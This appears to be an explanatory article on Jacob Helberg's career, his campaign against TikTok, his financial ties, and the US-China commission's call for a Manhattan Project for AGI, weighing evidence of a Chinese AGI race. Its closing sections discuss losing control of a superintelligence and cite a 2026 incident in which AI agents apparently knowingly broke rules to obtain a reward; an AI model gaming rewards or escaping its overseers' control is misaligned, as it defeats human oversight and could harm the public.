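# Jacob Helberg on competition with China and a Manhattan Project for AGI

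## Who is Jacob Helberg, and how did he gain influence over technology policy?

Jacob Helberg is a technology adviser and political donor who became a US Under Secretary of State in October 2025. Before that, he worked at Google, advised the head of the defense software company Palantir, and served on a commission that advises Congress on China. In November 2024, the commission called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence, and Helberg's public advocacy of the idea made him well known in debates on AI.

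Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that matches or exceeds people at all cognitive tasks. Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds the best human experts in every field.

### The commission

Congress created the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission in 2000, and congressional leaders appoint its twelve members for two-year terms, according to the commission's *U.S.-China Commission Announces the Reappointment of Dennis C. Shea*. The Republican and Democratic leaders in each chamber appoint three members apiece, so neither party can appoint a majority. The commission's mandate, as quoted in the National Bureau of Asian Research's *Roy Kamphausen Appointed to U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission* (2018), is to monitor the security implications of trade with China, report to Congress every year, and recommend "legislative and administrative action" where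 appropriate.

Those recommendations are not binding. To make one law, a member of Congress has to turn it into a bill, which then needs votes and a signature. A commissioner's influence is mostly personal and comes from speaking at hearings, having staff who prepare briefings, and having a standing reason to talk to lawmakers.

### From Google to the State Department

Helberg grew up in Paris and studied international affairs at George Washington University. He then joined the founding team of GeoQuant, a startup that forecast political risk for investors. From 2016 to 2020 he worked at Google on what the company calls foreign interference, meaning covert attempts by governments to shape what people in other countries read and watch. George Washington University's profile *Jacob Helberg* credits him with writing Google's company-wide strategy on the problem and helping to lead investigations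 of state-sponsored accounts. One of his projects used software to detect news sites that misrepresented their owners or country of origin. Helberg has said that many colleagues believed technology would make authoritarian countries freer, but that he came to think governments would use everyday technology as a weapon.

Helberg then held think-tank posts at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, Brookings, Stanford and the Center for a New American Security. *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026), a profile by the Revolving Door Project, a campaign group hostile to him, objects that he published no research in these posts and that defense contractors fund several of the institutions. If so, the posts probably did less for his influence than *The Wires of War*, his 2021 book on technological conflict with China and Russia. Helberg says that Kevin McCarthy, then the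 leader of the House Republicans, displayed the book on his wall and passed it around among colleagues. McCarthy later appointed him to the commission.

Sources differ on when McCarthy chose Helberg for the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission. The commission's website dates the choice to 2022 and describes McCarthy as Speaker of the House, but he became Speaker only in January 2023. The site's entry for Helberg is dated 8 February 2023, and his term ran to the end of 2024. A two-year term ending then would have begun in January 2023, so most likely McCarthy chose him around the turn of the year and he served in 2023 and 2024.

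In 2023 he also became senior adviser to Alex Karp, Palantir's chief executive. Palantir sells software that combines an organization's scattered data so that its staff can search it and act on it. Armies and intelligence agencies are major customers, and the company now also markets AI tools to them. It is not clear what Helberg did for Karp day to day. He wrote an essay for a journal of the Palantir Foundation, the company's charitable affiliate, in favor of a single federal rule on AI that would override state laws. He has denied that Palantir had any part in his best-known campaign, which was against TikTok.

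Helberg left Palantir for government. According to the Milken Institute's *Jacob Helberg*, he advised the White House Council of Economic Advisers before taking up his State Department post.

### The campaign against TikTok

In *Jacob Helberg*, a 2021 interview with his former master's program at NYU, Helberg proposed that Washington refuse to let the Chinese Communist Party control critical digital infrastructure "in whole or in part". He did not yet have an audience for the idea. Officials would decide case by case, and courts would review their decisions. TikTok, the video app from the Chinese company ByteDance, was the obvious case because about 170 million Americans used it.

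Helberg found his audience through a 2022 dinner that brought together about 100 venture capitalists and lawmakers on Washington's Embassy Row, according to the Daily Herald's *The tech billionaires who helped ban TikTok want to write AI rules*, a reprint of a May 2024 Washington Post article. The original purpose was to introduce lawmakers to startups that wanted to sell defense technology. Later dinners became a back channel between investors such as Palantir co-founder Peter Thiel and members of both parties. The dinners grew into the Hill and Valley Forum, which Helberg co-founded and which brings technology executives and investors together with members of Congress.

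For more than a year Helberg accepted every invitation to speak or appear on television, and flew to Washington as often as three times a week. By March 2024 he said he had spoken to over 100 members of Congress about TikTok, as The Intercept noted in *Tech Official Pushing TikTok Ban Could Reap Windfall From U.S.–China Cold War* (2024). At a commission hearing that February he called the app "a scourge attacking our children and our social fabric".

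Helberg argued that ByteDance could hand over Americans' data without telling even its American staff, because a 2017 Chinese law obliges companies and citizens to help the state's intelligence services and to keep that help secret. He also argued that whoever controls TikTok's algorithm can promote or bury a subject, because the algorithm determines what users see more than their choice of friends does.

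Public evidence supported the first part. ByteDance had admitted that staff "spied on the private data of journalists" to find their sources, as senators put it in a letter that the Office of Senator Richard Blumenthal (2023) published and The Daily Wire reported. The senators also cited reporting that TikTok's product development, including its recommendation system, remained in China. Helberg relied on accounts from former employees. In a 2024 radio interview with David Remnick, WNYC Studios' *How a Tech Executive Lobbied Lawmakers for the TikTok Ban*, he cited Evan Turner, who had described sending ByteDance workers in Beijing spreadsheets with the names, email addresses and locations of hundreds of thousands of American users. TikTok's chief executive had testified that Americans' data was stored on American servers under American managers.

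None of this established that the Chinese government had used the data, and Remnick pressed Helberg when he said one could "easily imagine" it happening. Helberg answered that the United States also limits foreign ownership of traditional media without waiting for proof of harm. That is a fair argument for a precaution, but it doesn't support his other claim, that TikTok was the most potent espionage operation China had ever run against the United States. That claim needs evidence of actual spying. On influence, he cited statistical work by the Network Contagion Research Institute, a think tank, which he said showed that TikTok's content matched Chinese censorship rules. ByteDance denied doing Beijing's bidding. Lawmakers had seen more material in classified briefings, and according to Net Influencer's *The TikTok Briefings*, two senators asked for it to be made public.

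In March 2024 the House voted 352 to 65 for a bill that would ban TikTok unless ByteDance sold it. Fortune (2024) called the margin impressive but rated the bill's chances in the Senate far lower. In April Helberg and the investor Vinod Khosla took out a full-page advertisement in the New York Times calling TikTok a "weapon of war". The two men asked readers whether they would let North Korea or Iran own a channel that most teenagers watched for almost two hours a day. Helberg responded to the complaint that the bill singled out one company by telling CNBC that "sometimes we do target individual companies, when national security is at stake" (reposted by Newsio, 2024). The Senate voted 79 to 18 later that month, and President Biden signed the law on 24 April.

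Accounts differ on how much Helberg contributed to the law. The Washington Post credited his group with helping to draft and promote it, and Jewish Insider, in *Top Silicon Valley donor cites anti-Israel left in his shift from Biden* (2024), called him one of its major behind-the-scenes architects. The New York Times account, which the Hawaii Tribune-Herald ran in shortened form as *‘Thunder run’* (2024), does not mention him. It says that two House Republicans, Steve Scalise and Cathy McMorris Rodgers, began the effort in March 2023, and that a group of fewer than 20 people worked on the text in secret, with advice from Justice Department officials on how it could survive a court challenge. The accounts are compatible if Helberg mainly promoted the bill and built a coalition for it, rather than drafting it, and the votes he helped to gather mattered for a bill that went from introduction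 to signature in seven weeks.

A week after the signing, the Hill and Valley Forum held its first public event. More than 100 technology chiefs and investors were expected, according to the notice in NYU's *A.I. Leaders Press Advantage With Congress as China Tensions Rise* (2024). Chuck Schumer, the Senate's Democratic leader, spoke, and Donald Trump sent a video message. The subject had already shifted to AI, with talk of an "AI Pearl Harbor". The Post also reported that Helberg and associates were drafting an executive order for a future President Trump that would scrap Biden's rules on AI. Helberg declined to comment. Trump revoked Biden's order on returning to office, but he had other reasons and other advisers, and no public document ties the revocation to Helberg's draft.

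TikTok argued in court that the law violated the First Amendment, and it pointed to more than $1.5 billion of spending on data protection, as Fortune (2024) reported. Helberg responded to the free speech argument by saying that TikTok is a newspaper and not a public square, because it exercises editorial control over what it amplifies. This was an odd argument, since American law strongly protects newspapers' editorial choices. His comparison with limits on foreign ownership was better. In *TikTok v. Garland*, on 17 January 2025, the Supreme Court upheld the law without a dissent. The justices assumed that the law burdened speech but found the danger of Chinese data collection, the better-documented part of Helberg's case, reason enough to uphold it. They did not rest the ruling on propaganda.

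Helberg had told Remnick that the law was "unassailable" and that TikTok would face a ban if ByteDance let the deadline pass. He was right that the law would survive in court. But when the deadline passed on 19 January 2025, the app went offline only briefly, and Trump, the candidate Helberg had backed, repeatedly postponed enforcement. Reuters reported a plan for an American company with diluted Chinese ownership (*Senators urge Trump to back Congressional plan for TikTok sale extension*, KSL). In January 2026 TikTok announced a similar joint venture, with mostly American owners and ByteDance holding 19.9 percent. It is debatable whether this satisfies the law. In a letter to the new company, Senator Edward Markey's office stressed that Congress had called for an end to any "operational relationship" between ByteDance and the new owner.

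### Donations, holdings and the conflict-of-interest charge

In 2020 Helberg gave hundreds of thousands of dollars to Biden's campaign and to other Democrats. By May 2024 he had given $1 million to support Trump, and he told Jewish Insider that the Democratic Party had changed more than he had. His stated reasons for switching were antisemitism on the left after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, his rejection of a worldview that divides people into oppressors and oppressed, Biden's proposed capital gains tax, and China.

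According to the Revolving Door Project, Helberg gave $1 million to a pro-Trump super PAC for the 2024 election, $844,600 to a joint fund for Trump's campaign and the Republican Party, and several smaller sums, and his consulting firm gave another $100,000. One of the smaller sums, $11,600 to a joint committee, equals the sum of two others, so the group may have counted the same money twice, but the total is a little under $2 million either way.

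Critics accused Helberg of self-interest before he took his government job. In March 2024 The Intercept pointed out that he was advising Congress on the Chinese threat while working for Palantir, a contractor that stood to profit from it. William Hartung of the Quincy Institute, a think tank that favors military restraint, called this "a clear conflict-of-interest". Other experts saw no legal bar to his serving. Scott Amey of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, wanted Helberg to make clear each time which employer he was speaking for. The commission's biography of him listed Palantir first, but nobody mentioned the company at the February hearing.

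Helberg told Remnick that a TikTok sale was "completely orthogonal" to Palantir's business, which is hard to dispute, since Palantir runs no social network. That answer is weaker on AI, where Palantir sells to the military and Helberg's group wanted more government spending on grants and contracts. On AI, he conceded the interest but argued that it did no harm, saying that companies that made weapons in the Second World War also profited and that the country gained more.

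The Revolving Door Project counted 1,614 entries in the 2025 financial disclosure Helberg filed for his State Department post. The forms ask only for ranges, which put the total value between $112 million and $426 million or more. His Palantir shares were worth between $100,001 and $250,000, less than a quarter of one percent of the total. Critics who focus on those shares therefore miss most of his exposure to AI, which lay in other companies and in venture capital funds.

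In his ethics agreement of 5 May 2025, the U.S. Office of Government Ethics' *Ethics Undertakings* (2025), Helberg promised to leave Palantir and sell his shares in it within 90 days of confirmation. He and his husband, the investor Keith Rabois, would also sell a long list of other holdings:

| What they agreed to sell | What Rabois could keep |
|---|---|
| Palantir shares | Equity and a share of profits in funds of Founders Fund, his former firm |
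| Listed companies, including Alphabet, Amazon, Apple and AMD | Equity and a share of profits in funds of Khosla Ventures, where he is a managing director |
| Fifteen private companies, including the drone maker Saildrone and the manufacturer Hadrian | |
| Dozens of venture funds, including several of Sequoia's | |

The Revolving Door Project writes that Helberg "retained his interests" in Founders Fund and Khosla Ventures. The agreement describes those interests as his husband's, but the Project's error matters little because the law treats a spouse's holdings as the official's own. Bloomberg Law reported in *Ex-Palantir Adviser to Keep SpaceX, OpenAI Stakes in Trump Role* (2025) that the couple kept stakes in OpenAI, Anduril, SpaceX and Neuralink through such funds.

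In return, Helberg agreed not to take part in any "particular matter" that would directly and predictably affect the funds or the companies in them, and not to share nonpublic information with Rabois. He also agreed to a screening process at the State Department and acknowledged a "heightened risk" of conflict in nine groups of industries, with AI software listed first. Senators had no substantial discussion of these potential conflicts at his confirmation hearing in June 2025, according to *Tech Insider Helberg Poised to Shape U.S. Foreign Policy While Retaining Tech* (Shaw, 2025).

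The Senate confirmed Helberg on 7 October 2025. He later certified, in the U.S. Office of Government Ethics' *Ethics Agreement Compliance Certification*, that he had completed the sales, was recusing himself where required and had received no waiver. It is unclear how far the recusals reach. The department had advised that they would not substantially limit his work. The agreement listed the work he expected to do, including oil and gas exports, critical minerals, sanctions and reviews of foreign investment, but did not mention AI by name. Two months after his confirmation, he launched Pax Silica, a coalition on AI supply chains. The recusal rule covers decisions that affect "a discrete and identifiable class of companies". A coalition of governments may be too broad to count, but a deal that favored a handful of AI firms probably would. The certification form does not require officials to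 list the matters from which they have recused themselves, so the public cannot check how Helberg has applied the rule.

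## Why does Helberg say the United States must stay ahead, and what did the commission propose?

Helberg's 2021 book was mostly about who controls the internet. By February 2024, when he co-chaired a commission hearing on technology, he was arguing that America's military and economic strength depend on staying technologically ahead of China. The commission made its AGI recommendation nine months later.

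### *The Wires of War*

In *The Wires of War*, Helberg argues that authoritarian states led by China and Russia are already fighting a war against the democracies, using everyday commercial technologies as weapons. He calls it the "Gray War" because it falls between open war and peace. In his own summary of the book, he writes that great powers still compete for power but avoid direct war because it would now do so much damage. Large nuclear weapons are of little use in this competition, since a government can only use them to threaten total destruction. Drones, phone networks and AI do less damage, and a government can often deny that it was behind an attack, so it can use them every day. Helberg calls this the "usability-destructiveness paradox".

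Axios' *Book* (2021) explains that Helberg divides the war into a front end and a back end. The front end is what people see on their screens, including news, apps and social media. Helberg argues that censors, who used to block information, now also change how high it appears in a feed. A government can publish so much material on a subject that readers never reach its critics, or it can publish a fringe story and artificially boost it until mainstream outlets pick it up.

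The back end is the underlying hardware, such as phones, cables, satellites and 5G networks. Helberg considers it the greater danger, according to the review of *The Wires of War* in Publishers Weekly (2021). He cites a 2010 risk assessment for the Dutch telecoms company KPN, which found that the Chinese supplier Huawei could have unrestricted access to everything on KPN's network, including political leaders' conversations. Helberg's summary contains no evidence that Huawei used this access, and his case against TikTok had the same gap. He also argues that the United States has disarmed itself by letting its factories move to China, which could cut off supplies in a crisis.

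Helberg wanted the democracies to form a "techno-bloc" with secure networks, including a Western alternative to Chinese 5G equipment. He wanted Washington to be able to impose "cyber sanctions" restricting access to technology and platforms controlled by hostile governments, which is close to what the TikTok law later did. He also wanted it to review what American companies do abroad, much as a federal committee already reviews foreign purchases of American companies. Kirkus Reviews also lists an overhaul of science education and closer cooperation between business and government among his proposals. None of these lists includes a crash program to build AI.

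Reviews of Helberg's book were mixed. Kirkus found the evidence "unnervingly convincing". Publishers Weekly liked the call for a compact of democracies but was less persuaded by his claim that breaking up the largest American technology companies would threaten national security. Literary Hub attributes the harshest review to Joseph C. Sternberg of the Wall Street Journal, who complained that Helberg had little new to offer and was cagey about what Google knew. In the extract on Book Marks, Sternberg summarizes the recommendations as "trust us elites more." The complaint about Google matters most because working there was Helberg's main claim to know something that other writers on China did not.

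### The parity argument

Helberg's opening statement of 1 February 2024, in the transcript of the commission's hearing *Current and Emerging Technologies in U.S.-China Economic and National Security Competition* (2024), is his most complete short explanation of why he thinks the United States cannot settle for parity with China. It does not use the term AGI or call for the government to build it.

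Helberg first argued that the United States can prevent a great-power war only if nobody doubts it would win, and that it can't be sure of winning without better technology than its rivals. But in his book, he had attributed the absence of such wars to the damage they would cause, an explanation that doesn't require American superiority. The United States and the Soviet Union deterred each other for decades with roughly equal nuclear arsenals. Superiority probably matters more in a limited war, such as one over Taiwan, where a nuclear threat is harder to believe.

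Helberg then described AI as "a factory for intelligence", a system that can solve any puzzle, from finding a flaw in an enemy's software to locating tanks in a satellite image. In early 2024, separate programs did most of these jobs. General-purpose models can now do several of them, so the description is still accurate. It is less clear that a military needs the most advanced general model. The commission's chapter *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* cited a count of 119 AI contracts that the Chinese military awarded between April and November 2020, of which 38 percent were for autonomous vehicles and 17 percent for surveillance and reconnaissance. That sample is old and leaves out classified work. But the commission also judged that national security uses probably need only a fraction of the computing infrastructure that commercial uses need, so a country could lag in the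 largest commercial models and still equip its drones with AI.

In the economic part of his statement, Helberg said that China has four times the American population, so if it caught up in technology and productivity, it could have four times the GDP and "maybe four times our military". He concluded that "parity means the West is losing" and that the goal should be dominance.

The multiplication is right. In 2024 China had about 1.41 billion people and the United States about 340 million, a ratio of 4.1. American GDP was about $29 trillion and China's about $19 trillion at market exchange rates, so the average person in China produced about 16 percent as much as the average American. The table shows how China's GDP would grow if that percentage rose and nothing else changed.

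| Chinese output per person, as a share of American | China's GDP | Compared with the US economy |
|---|---|---|
| 16 percent (actual, 2024) | $19 trillion | 0.6 times |
| 24 percent | $29 trillion | Equal |
| 50 percent | $60 trillion | 2.1 times |
| 100 percent (parity) | $120 trillion | 4.1 times |

China's economy would therefore overtake America's long before its output per person matched America's. If China's output per person grew three percent a year faster, it would have the larger economy in about 15 years but would need more than 60 to catch up per person. This contradicts another of Helberg's claims in the same statement, that the nation with the most advanced technology will also have the larger economy. The United States could be twice as productive per person as China and still have half its GDP. A modest lead in technology won't keep the American economy larger, because that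 requires staying more than four times as productive per person.

The United States may already have fallen behind China on one measure. Goods and services cost less in China, and after adjusting for this, China's economy is the larger of the two, as West (2025) notes in an essay on *The Wires of War*. The gap was about 30 percent in 2024. Adjusted figures are a better guide than market exchange rates to how many soldiers and ships a country can pay for at home, though not to what it can buy abroad, so they deserve more weight in an argument about military power than Helberg gave them.

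Helberg's step from GDP to military spending also assumes that both countries spend the same share of their income on defense. The United States spends about 3.4 percent and China, by outside estimates, about 1.7 percent. At those rates, a China with four times the GDP would have about twice the American military budget, which would still be alarming. However, Helberg drew a conclusion about "the West" from figures for the United States alone. The United States, the European Union, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Canada and Australia together have about 1.1 billion people. China's population is 4.1 times that of the United States but only 1.3 times that of the whole group. The techno-bloc in Helberg's book is therefore a good response to the disadvantage he calculated.

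### Does a lead in AI bring a lead in productivity?

Most of the productivity gap between China and the United States has little to do with the most advanced technology. Output per person in Beijing was about $32,000 in 2024. If the rest of China reached that level, the country's GDP would be about $45 trillion, one and a half times America's, without any new inventions. Equal technology doesn't guarantee equal productivity either. Japan has had access to most of the same technology as the United States for decades, but its output per person is still about 60 percent of the American level after adjusting for prices.

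Productivity depends on how widely people use a technology, and the commission's own chapter cites research on a "diffusion deficit", meaning that China struggles to adopt AI innovations at scale in universities and industry. If that research is right, the United States has an advantage that doesn't depend on having the best model, and it could lose that advantage if China got better at using second-best ones. The commission also found that Chinese companies had built much of their early AI on American models that anyone could download. A lead in such models is hard to turn into a lasting productivity gap, because the other side soon benefits from them too.

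Helberg supported the link between technology and wealth by comparing Israel with Nigeria. Nigeria has more than 21 times as many people and 37 billion barrels of oil, he said, yet Israel has the larger economy and the stronger military, and "the reason is technology." Israel's economy is larger at market exchange rates, but Nigeria's is more than twice as large after adjusting for prices. Even at market rates, Nigeria's GDP was more than one and a half times Israel's as recently as 2014, when Israel was already far more advanced technologically. The biggest changes since then have been in the price of oil and the value of Nigeria's currency.

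The comparison also can't show that technology is the cause, because the two countries differ in almost everything else that could matter, including schooling, the reliability of courts and electricity, internal conflict, and billions of dollars a year in American military aid to Israel. Several of these are reasons Israel has advanced technology. And Israel didn't invent most of what makes it richer than Nigeria. It uses computers, medicines and machines that are for sale everywhere, which again suggests that adopting technology matters more than being first.

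If AGI could do all cognitive work, a country's output would depend less on its population and more on its chips and power stations. Being first might then matter a great deal, but the population argument would no longer hold, since parity in AI would not multiply China's economy by four. The balance would depend on computing power, where the commission found the United States ahead, and on electricity, of which China generates more than twice as much. Helberg's claims that AI will make intelligence a factory product and that China's larger population will decide the contest at parity therefore weaken each other.

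### The AGI recommendation

The commission published its *2024 Report to Congress* on 19 November 2024, with 32 recommendations. It listed ten as especially important and put AGI first. Congress should "establish and fund" a Manhattan Project-like program "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI, and it should do two specific things:

- Give the executive branch broad authority to sign contracts lasting several years, along with money for leading AI, cloud and data center companies "and others".
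- Direct the Secretary of Defense to give a DX rating to "items in the artificial intelligence ecosystem".

Multiyear authority matters because Congress normally provides money one year at a time. A company that has to build a data center and secure a power supply wants to know that the government will still be paying several years later.

A DX rating provides no money, but it gives an order priority under the Defense Priorities and Allocations System, a set of federal rules on whose orders a supplier fills first. Suppliers must normally accept rated orders, and when they can't deliver everything on time, they must fill DX orders first, then orders with the lower DO rating, then unrated orders. Suppose an American chip company will have 10,000 AI chips ready in March. A cloud company ordered 6,000 of them a year ago, without a rating. A radar manufacturer then places a DO order for 3,000,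 and the AGI program places a DX order for 5,000. The program gets its 5,000, the radar manufacturer gets its 3,000, and the cloud company gets 2,000 and waits for the rest. The chip company must also pass the rating on when it orders the parts it needs, so its suppliers have to give those orders priority too.

A DX rating would be a powerful tool for one program with a clear list of needs. These ratings normally go to named programs, such as nuclear missile submarines, and "items in the artificial intelligence ecosystem" could cover almost every server and transformer that an AI company buys. If all the AI companies held DX orders, the rating would no longer determine whose orders were filled first. It also has little force abroad. According to the commission, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all of the most advanced chips. The US government could order Nvidia, which designs them,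 to send its stock to the program first, but it could not compel a factory in Taiwan to make more.

The definition of the goal is less clear than the tools. According to the commission, AGI is "as good as or better than human capabilities across all cognitive domains" and also "would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task". A system that equaled a competent professional at everything would meet the first condition and fail the second. The second is close to superintelligence. The journalist Garrison Lovely (2024), in *The Obsolete Newsletter*, pointed out the contradiction on the day of publication and added that it isn't clear what achieving such a goal would even mean. This is more than a quibble about words, because officials would need to know when the program had succeeded, and because a machine that outperforms every expert is much harder to supervise than one that matches an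 average worker. (MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, quoted the definition with "usurp" in place of "surpass", which sounds more ominous. The commission's published text has "surpass".)

The commission didn't specify a budget, deadline or lead agency. It didn't say who would own the resulting system, how to protect it from theft, or what safety tests it should pass before use. The rest of the report doesn't provide these details either. The chapter on emerging technologies discusses chips, data centers, models and military AI at length, but AGI appears only in the recommendation itself. Lovely found no other mention of it in the report's 793 pages. A box in the chapter describes talks between Washington and Beijing on AI safety but attaches no conditions to the program.

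The commission was vague about AGI but more precise in some of its other proposals. It proposed a task force on export controls with its own budget and staff, reporting to the national security advisor, and it named the Department of Health and Human Services to oversee Chinese involvement in American biotechnology. Michael Kuiken, one of the commissioners, explained the vagueness about AGI to Axios in February 2025, saying that the program would have to work through contracts with AI companies and that "we sort of left that to the executive branch". Asked about the danger of losing control of AGI, he said that there were risks to confront along the way and that he would rather the American government had it than the Chinese one. His answer gives a reason to want to be first, but it doesn't cover what the program's managers should do if their system turns out to be unsafe.

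### How much like the Manhattan Project?

Kuiken also told Axios that the Manhattan Project and the Apollo program "were all contracts with industry", which is half right. The chemical company DuPont built and ran the plutonium reactors at Hanford for its costs plus a one-dollar fee, and other companies ran the uranium plants at Oak Ridge. But the Army directed the work, and the government owned the factories, the material and the bombs. The commission's proposal would have the government pay companies that already own their models and data centers, and it contains nothing about taking ownership of either.

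The project would also be less secret than the original, which The Washington Times (2024) described as a "secret World War II-era crash project". Most members of Congress did not know what they were paying for, and Harry Truman received a full briefing only after he became president, though Soviet spies still infiltrated it. The commission publicly asked Congress to fund a race, and the companies that would carry it out sell their products around the world and employ researchers who move between rivals.

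The Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion, or a little over $30 billion in today's money. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft had combined capital spending of more than $200 billion in 2024, much of it for AI. No company would have built an atomic bomb in 1942 without the government, but several were already trying to build AGI when the commission reported. A public program the size of the original would add modestly to what these companies were spending. Its main effect would more likely come from the DX rating and from whatever control the government got in return for its money. The commission described the rating in one sentence and did not discuss control.

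### Who was behind it?

The idea seems to have come from Kuiken, a former adviser to Senator Schumer. He told Axios that when he "put this idea on the table," he said his fellow commissioners should assume that China could surprise them at any time and should not count on intelligence agencies to warn them. He is not among the commissioners listed in the transcript of the February hearing, so he probably made the proposal between then and November. Helberg's part in the drafting is unknown, although the chapter containing the recommendation draws on the hearing he co-chaired.

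All 12 members voted to approve the report. They were voting on the whole document, which covered subjects from online shopping to Taiwan, so the result shows that no member objected to the AGI recommendation strongly enough to reject the report, but not that all 12 had studied that recommendation closely.

Helberg became the proposal's public face because he spoke for it to Reuters on the day it was published. Martina and Tong (2024), in *U.S. Government Commission Pushes Manhattan Project-Style AI Initiative*, quoted him as saying that countries that are first to exploit rapid technological change "can often cause shifts in the global balance of power". He justified the urgency by claiming that "China is racing towards AGI". His one practical suggestion was faster permits for data centers, since a shortage of energy was holding back the training of large models. Faster permits are not among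 the recommendation's two specific measures, and they would help AI companies whether or not Congress created the program.

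## Is China racing to AGI, and would an American crash program make anyone safer?

Helberg told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI", which could mean that some Chinese companies want to build AGI, or that the Chinese government is putting the country's resources behind building it first. Some companies certainly wanted to build it, including DeepSeek, whose founder had already said publicly that AGI was its goal. But only a government effort would call for a response like the Manhattan Project, and the evidence for such an effort is much weaker.

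### What the evidence showed in 2024

Garrison Lovely, the journalist who pointed out the commission's contradictory definition of AGI, also searched its report for evidence supporting Helberg's claim and found none. The report describes China's wish to lead the world in AI, but the State Council's 2017 plan for getting there has fairly ordinary targets. It aims for an AI industry worth 1 trillion yuan by 2030, which Lovely put at about $190 billion in today's money. A commercial forecast he cited put the Chinese market at $155 billion by then. A government that expected to build a machine capable of all cognitive work would probably have set a higher target. Helberg did not reply to Lovely's request for comment.

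A public plan from 2017 is weak evidence of what Beijing privately wanted seven years later, and Lovely did not claim to have shown that China wasn't racing. He objected that a commission calling for a race should have been able to produce some evidence of one. He also found basic mistakes about AI in the report, which refers to "ChatGPT-3", a product that never existed, and describes OpenAI, a company, as "a closed model". These mistakes have no bearing on Beijing's intentions, but they suggest that nobody with much technical knowledge read the draft closely. The commission's own findings were not especially alarming either. It judged that the United States led in advanced chips, computing power and the best models, though a country that is behind can still be racing.

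The commission could have used better evidence. William Hannas (2023), in *Managing the dual challenges of Chinese technology appropriation*, told a House subcommittee that China had a "declared intent" to create AGI and gain a first-mover advantage. Hannas, a former CIA officer who studies Chinese technology at Georgetown University, warned against looking only at large language models, where China was then behind. Chinese scientists were also trying to copy how the brain works, in some 30 laboratories and centers, and to connect brains directly to computers. The Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, which opened in 2020, planned a staff of 1,000. Its director, Zhu Songchun, had ranked the effort to build AGI with China's development of nuclear weapons, missiles and satellites, much the same comparison that the commission later made.

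But Zhu was a researcher arguing for his own field, and the "declared intent" depends partly on a translation. Hannas renders the Chinese phrase *tongyong rengong zhineng* as AGI. *Two Loops*, a paper by Ngor Luong (2026) for the commission itself, cites a 2022 study by Hannas and colleagues to explain that in Chinese documents the phrase means broadly capable AI and doesn't imply equality with human intelligence. An official who promises "general AI" may mean better factory software. The brain-inspired work has also mattered less so far than Hannas expected, since the Chinese models that came close to the American ones in 2025 were large language models.

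### China since DeepSeek

In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a model that reasons through a problem in steps before answering. It came close to the best American models only four months after OpenAI previewed its first model of this kind. Other Chinese companies followed. In January 2026, according to Luong, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 equaled OpenAI's GPT-5.2 on one combined index of benchmarks, at a quarter of the price. The American models were still slightly ahead on most measures. In late 2026 the best Chinese models trail the best American ones by some months.

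Chinese executives have also become more open about their ambitions. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) lists Alibaba, along with Meta, among the established technology companies that explicitly aim for superintelligence. Alibaba's chief executive had said AGI was now the company's main objective.

The money and computing power tell a different story. Luong compares the models with the largest known training runs of 2025:

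| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Largest known training run | Grok 4, 5 × 10²⁶ operations | Qwen3-Max, 1.5 × 10²⁵ operations |
| Capital spending on AI, 2025 | At least $350 billion (four companies) | Under $40 billion (main cloud providers) |

The American run was about 33 times larger. Another estimate puts Chinese spending at $98 billion, still less than a third of the American figure.

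Beijing's stated priority is getting AI into use. Its "AI+" initiative of August 2025 set targets for adoption in science, industry and public services. Luong describes two feedback loops behind this strategy. In the first, Chinese companies release models that anyone can download and adapt, and other developers' improvements feed into the next models. In the second, factories that use AI generate data that nobody could collect from the internet. At one factory in Guangdong, better quality inspection with cameras and AI cut equipment repair rates by 20 percent. This work needs small, specialized models and fairly ordinary chips. If Luong is right that China's lasting advantage could come from using AI this way, an American program to reach AGI first would do little to counter it.

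Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, add that governments were investing little in the most advanced models, that researchers still moved between countries, and that many companies gave their models away. A government in an all-out race would probably have stopped companies from doing this. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung reached a similar view in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (October 2026). They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who called the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". As far as public evidence goes, he is right about the Chinese government, but Alibaba and DeepSeek wanted AGI without any prompting from Americans.

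The main reason for doubt is that Luong leaves open whether Beijing prefers its present strategy or is adapting to a shortage of chips. If the shortage explains the strategy, China could change course once it had more chips. Helberg's claim may still come true, but he stated it as fact in 2024, and neither he nor the commission supported it with evidence.

### Why a race could defeat its own purpose

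In *The Manhattan Trap*, published a month after the commission's report, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept two assumptions behind the case for racing and argue that racing is a bad idea if both are true. One is that superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage, including the ability to stop a rival's nuclear retaliation. The other is that governments understand this and care most about their own survival.

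Suppose Washington starts a program and Beijing thinks it will succeed. China would expect to lose its nuclear deterrent, and with it any means of resisting American demands. It would have reason to attack American data centers before the program finished, with cyberattacks or conventional weapons, and hope that the war stayed limited. Katzke and Futerman consider three ways this might not happen:

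- Beijing might not realize what superintelligence could do. But then it wouldn't be racing, and the United States would have no need to.
- Washington might keep the program secret. But other governments could see the data centers and power supplies it needed.
- Beijing might expect to win. But then the race would be so close that neither side could afford to slow down for safety.

Theft makes this worse, because the program doesn't produce much of a lead if China can steal the American model, and China has more reason to attack if it can't.

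The same assumptions make it more likely that people lose control of the system. A decisive advantage requires AI to improve very quickly, because slow progress would give rivals time to catch up or interfere. But quick progress also gives researchers less time to check whether their methods of control still work. And a system that could defeat China's armed forces could presumably defeat America's. Even if the program's managers kept control, they would have as much power over other Americans as over China, which could endanger the democracy the program is meant to protect.

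The prediction of an attack seems to me the weakest step, and Rendall and colleagues also doubt it. Political leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until it exists. Bombing a nuclear-armed country's data centers is extremely dangerous and might not stop the program. Rendall and colleagues think an attack would become more likely if one side's AI were visibly improving itself rapidly. They also worry that a race would add to the existing danger of war over Taiwan.

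Their argument about control holds up better because it doesn't depend on what Beijing does. They cite investigations of a 2026 hacking incident involving OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, as evidence that AI systems will knowingly break rules to get a reward. This shows that developers have not solved the problem in systems much weaker than the one the commission wanted to acquire, though it doesn't show that a superintelligence would escape control.

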